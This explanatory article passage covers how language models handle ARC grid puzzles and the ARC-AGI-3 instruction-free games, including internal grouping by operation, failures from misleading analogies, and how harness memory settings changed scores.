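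The low score on "same and different" seems to conflict with evidence that language models recognise sameness well, both in ABA patterns and in symbol matrices. The likely explanation is that each item in those tests was a single token or symbol. In a grid, the solver must first work out which cells form an object, then compare whole objects by shape, colour or internal pattern. Solvers must also identify objects before they can order or count them, so trouble with this step could contribute to all three low scores.

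The ten test inputs show how reliably a model applies a rule it has found. Qwen3.5-27B got at least one input right in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. Its correct answers cluster by puzzle: if each answer had an independent 63 per cent chance of being right, it would have got all ten right in only about 1 per cent of the puzzles. For most puzzles, it either had a rule that works only for some inputs or had the right rule and made mistakes in applying it. The study doesn't distinguish between these, because the researchers didn't classify the rules as Beger and colleagues had.

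One experiment suggests that three demonstrations are often too few for a network to learn the right rule. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network, with about 18 million parameters, only on the demonstrations for these puzzles. It got 17.6 per cent of the test inputs right with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77.4 per cent with 24. With 24, it also solved all ten test inputs in 58 per cent of the puzzles, far more than Qwen3.5-27B.

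### Grouping by operation

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how models represent the puzzles internally. They recorded a model's internal values at the end of the third demonstration, when it should have enough information to work out the rule. Then they took a puzzle, a second puzzle with the same label and a third with a different label, and checked whether the second was closer to the first than the third was. By chance this would happen half the time. They repeated the check for four kinds of label. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where actions stood out most, the results were:

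| Puzzles with the same... | Closer than a puzzle with a different label |
|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% |
| Concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

The model tends to group puzzles by what happens to the objects. For example, it would probably represent "recolour the objects inside a frame" as more similar to "recolour the objects above a line", which shares its action, than to "delete the objects inside a frame", which shares the concept of being inside. The early layers mainly grouped puzzles by layout, and the grouping by action grew stronger in later layers.

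Puzzles with the same action might also look alike. Recolouring, for instance, leaves every shape in place. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only comparisons between puzzles with the same type of layout and similar colours, grid sizes and numbers of changed cells. The result for actions fell slightly, from 73.4 to 71.6 per cent. A comparison based on visible features alone reached 60 per cent.

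This is good evidence that the model has abstract representations of changes such as "recolour" or "move", because it represents them similarly across puzzles with different scenes and rules, which it couldn't do by matching surface features. The evidence is much weaker that it has general ideas of relations between objects, such as "inside" or "above". In half of the 16 concepts, properties like these decide which objects to change, but the selectors, which pick out those objects, had the least influence on how the model grouped the puzzles.

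A model that groups puzzles only weakly by relation could still represent those relations. For example, it could represent "inside" in a small part of its internal values, which would barely affect a measure of overall similarity. The small network trained from scratch gives some support to this. It grouped together all the puzzles in which objects grow outwards, but within that group it separated objects inside a container from those outside it, and objects above a reference point from those below. People asked to sort the puzzles might also group them by operation first.

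The grouping also does not show that a model uses these categories to solve the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting the model's internal values for a puzzle towards another group, say from "recolour" to "move", and checking whether the model then moves the objects. The same method could test the relations, by trying to change "inside" to "outside" while keeping the action the same.

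## Can AI systems learn the rules of unfamiliar games?

An ARC puzzle comes with worked examples of its rule, but ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of Chollet's test, uses small video games without instructions. The player has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. Leading models scored below 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. By September one of them could finish nearly every game, usually in fewer moves than people needed. Part of this improvement came from changes to the software that connects a model to the games.

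### The first two versions

The first version, ARC-AGI-1, was hard for AI for about five years. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved roughly 20 per cent of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations. In December 2024 an early version of o3, called o3-preview, scored 76 per cent, and 88 per cent with much more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI said o3-preview had trained on 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The model was therefore very familiar with this type of puzzle, although the test puzzles themselves were private.

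ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version, but its puzzles combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. The best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent in December 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent on the second version and 98.5 per cent on the first.

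The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, doubts that such scores come entirely from reasoning about new problems. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle. Those are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. A private puzzle would then be new, but probably close to one the model had practised on.

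### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. The screen is a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". As in the grid puzzles, players need only basic ideas, which here include simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

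Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. In the game ar25, for example, the first level involves mirrored movement. In the second, the player can also move the mirror's axis, so the mirroring rule still applies but is no longer enough to solve the level.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. The foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

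The score depends on the number of moves. If *h* is the median number of moves among people who completed a level and *a* is the number the model took, then

level score = (h/a)²

A model that needs 20 moves where the median person needed 10 gets 25 per cent. The formula caps h/a, the ratio of human moves to the model's moves, at 1.15 so that one lucky exploit can't distort the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a player who completes the first three at the human pace but none of the others scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

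The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. A model that finished every level at the slowest pace allowed would still score 4 per cent. Scores at launch ranged from 0.1 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so the models must have failed to finish most of the levels.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize studied 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why the models failed. AI programs reviewed the recordings first, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the models often explained an unfamiliar game by comparing it to one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. It then used moves to test rules that ls20 doesn't have.

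These were real analogies, and the models retrieved the sources without a hint. But they seem to have retrieved them because of surface similarity, as people did when they remembered the hawk story because a later story also had a bird in it. The models then failed to drop the analogies that didn't fit.

The models also carried wrong rules from one level to the next. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while working from the wrong rule that a click teleported the character it controlled, because the level could be completed without the right one. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Finishing one level is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule, as is producing a correct grid, because a model can do either with a wrong rule.

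Other failures had little to do with analogy. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key poured or dipped paint. The level required turning the container the right way and then dipping it to copy a picture, but Opus never combined the two facts into that plan.

### How the interface affects the score

A *harness* is the software that passes information between a model and a game. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness simple so that every company's models play under the same conditions. OpenAI examined runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 per cent on the private games, and noticed two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the past moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

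OpenAI changed both settings. The model could keep its reasoning, and a record that grew too long was summarised instead of cut, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

The score rose when the model could keep what it had worked out, just as GPT-4's score on the shuffled alphabets rose when it could run code. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so much of its trouble came from losing its earlier work. Memory loss may also explain some of the failures in the recorded runs. In ar25, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirrored movement but kept returning to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, perhaps because it couldn't remember having ruled them out. However, memory loss doesn't explain why those games came up initially, and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below the average tester with both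 settings on.

A more elaborate harness can raise scores much further, but it may also supply some of the reasoning. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, though the team replayed the games with scores below 80 and counted the better result. Such gains don't always carry over to other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another.

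The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general settings available to every customer fair, but harnesses that contain knowledge of the test unfair. This distinction seems sensible, because a setting that preserves a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the human testers could also remember their own thoughts. The low scores from early 2026 are therefore good evidence of how models perform when they have poor memory of their own reasoning, but much weaker evidence of whether those models could infer a game's rules.

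### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models. It used both the standard harness and a *provider adapter*, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each move.

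| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. It scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none, when it presumably had little private reasoning to keep. Better handling of the long record may therefore explain much of the gap between the two harnesses.

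News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement in two months and can't be explained by the harness.

Using the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer moves than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with the more successful players. However, the score counts moves but not thinking, which favours a player that can work out many possibilities before acting. The testers also earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves. The best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game,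 far more than the $13 or so that the foundation paid testers per game attempted.

Astra's notes are the most direct evidence of how it represented the games. It invented a shorthand that identified colours by number, such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for a sequence of changes to mechanisms of two colours. Another note, `rotate=(49,18)`, records which cell to click to rotate something. Some of this applies only to the current position, but the notes also record what an operation does separately from where its control is, which is useful when a later level moves the control. Claude Opus 5 had already written rules as algebra in July, including equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

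In a separate test, Astra could run code and wrote a program to find its way through a maze game. It then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Beger and colleagues sorted rules for grid puzzles into intended and unintended ones, but the foundation didn't do this for Astra's rules. However, a wrong rule is much less likely to keep working through six levels that keep adding new demands than to produce one correct grid.

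Later models have done about as well. In ARC Prize's results for November, GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. With the standard harness, however, Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### Transfer between levels and between games

Using a rule from one level in the next is a kind of analogical transfer. The player has to match the objects in the new level with those in the old one, keep the rules that still hold and notice what has changed. Astra's results are strong evidence that a model can do this with rules it has just discovered. But the levels of a game share colours, shapes and controls, and the player has just finished the previous one. Surface similarity therefore makes the right source easy to find, and the mapping is close to a literal match.

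A high score also requires exploration and planning, and the score doesn't measure these separately from transfer. Some models that are good at inferring rules from examples do badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This low score isn't evidence of weak analogical reasoning, and Astra's high score doesn't prove that it has a strong general ability.

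The foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence. It describes the games as tightly limited in scope and format, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. In a deterministic game, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so one trial can show what it does, whereas a doctor testing whether a new drug works like an old one needs many patients. The foundation also warned in its paper that developers could train models on large numbers of similar games. The private games overlap little with the public ones, so memorising particular games doesn't help, but practising games of this type still could.

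The games are even less useful for testing far analogy, because their designers tried to prevent transfer between games. They compared each pair of games and considered the two too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined. This criterion makes the test harder to prepare for, but it also tends to exclude pairs of games that have the same rules but look completely different, which a test of far analogy would need.

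Researchers could build pairs of games that have the same rules but look different. Half the players would start with one game from a pair, and the other half with an unrelated game of similar difficulty. All of them would then play the second game from the pair. If the first group needed fewer moves, they would have transferred the rules despite the new appearance. If researchers didn't hint that the games were related, the experiment would also test retrieval, which is whether players think of the first game on their own. Gick and Holyoak tested retrieval this way with the fortress story.
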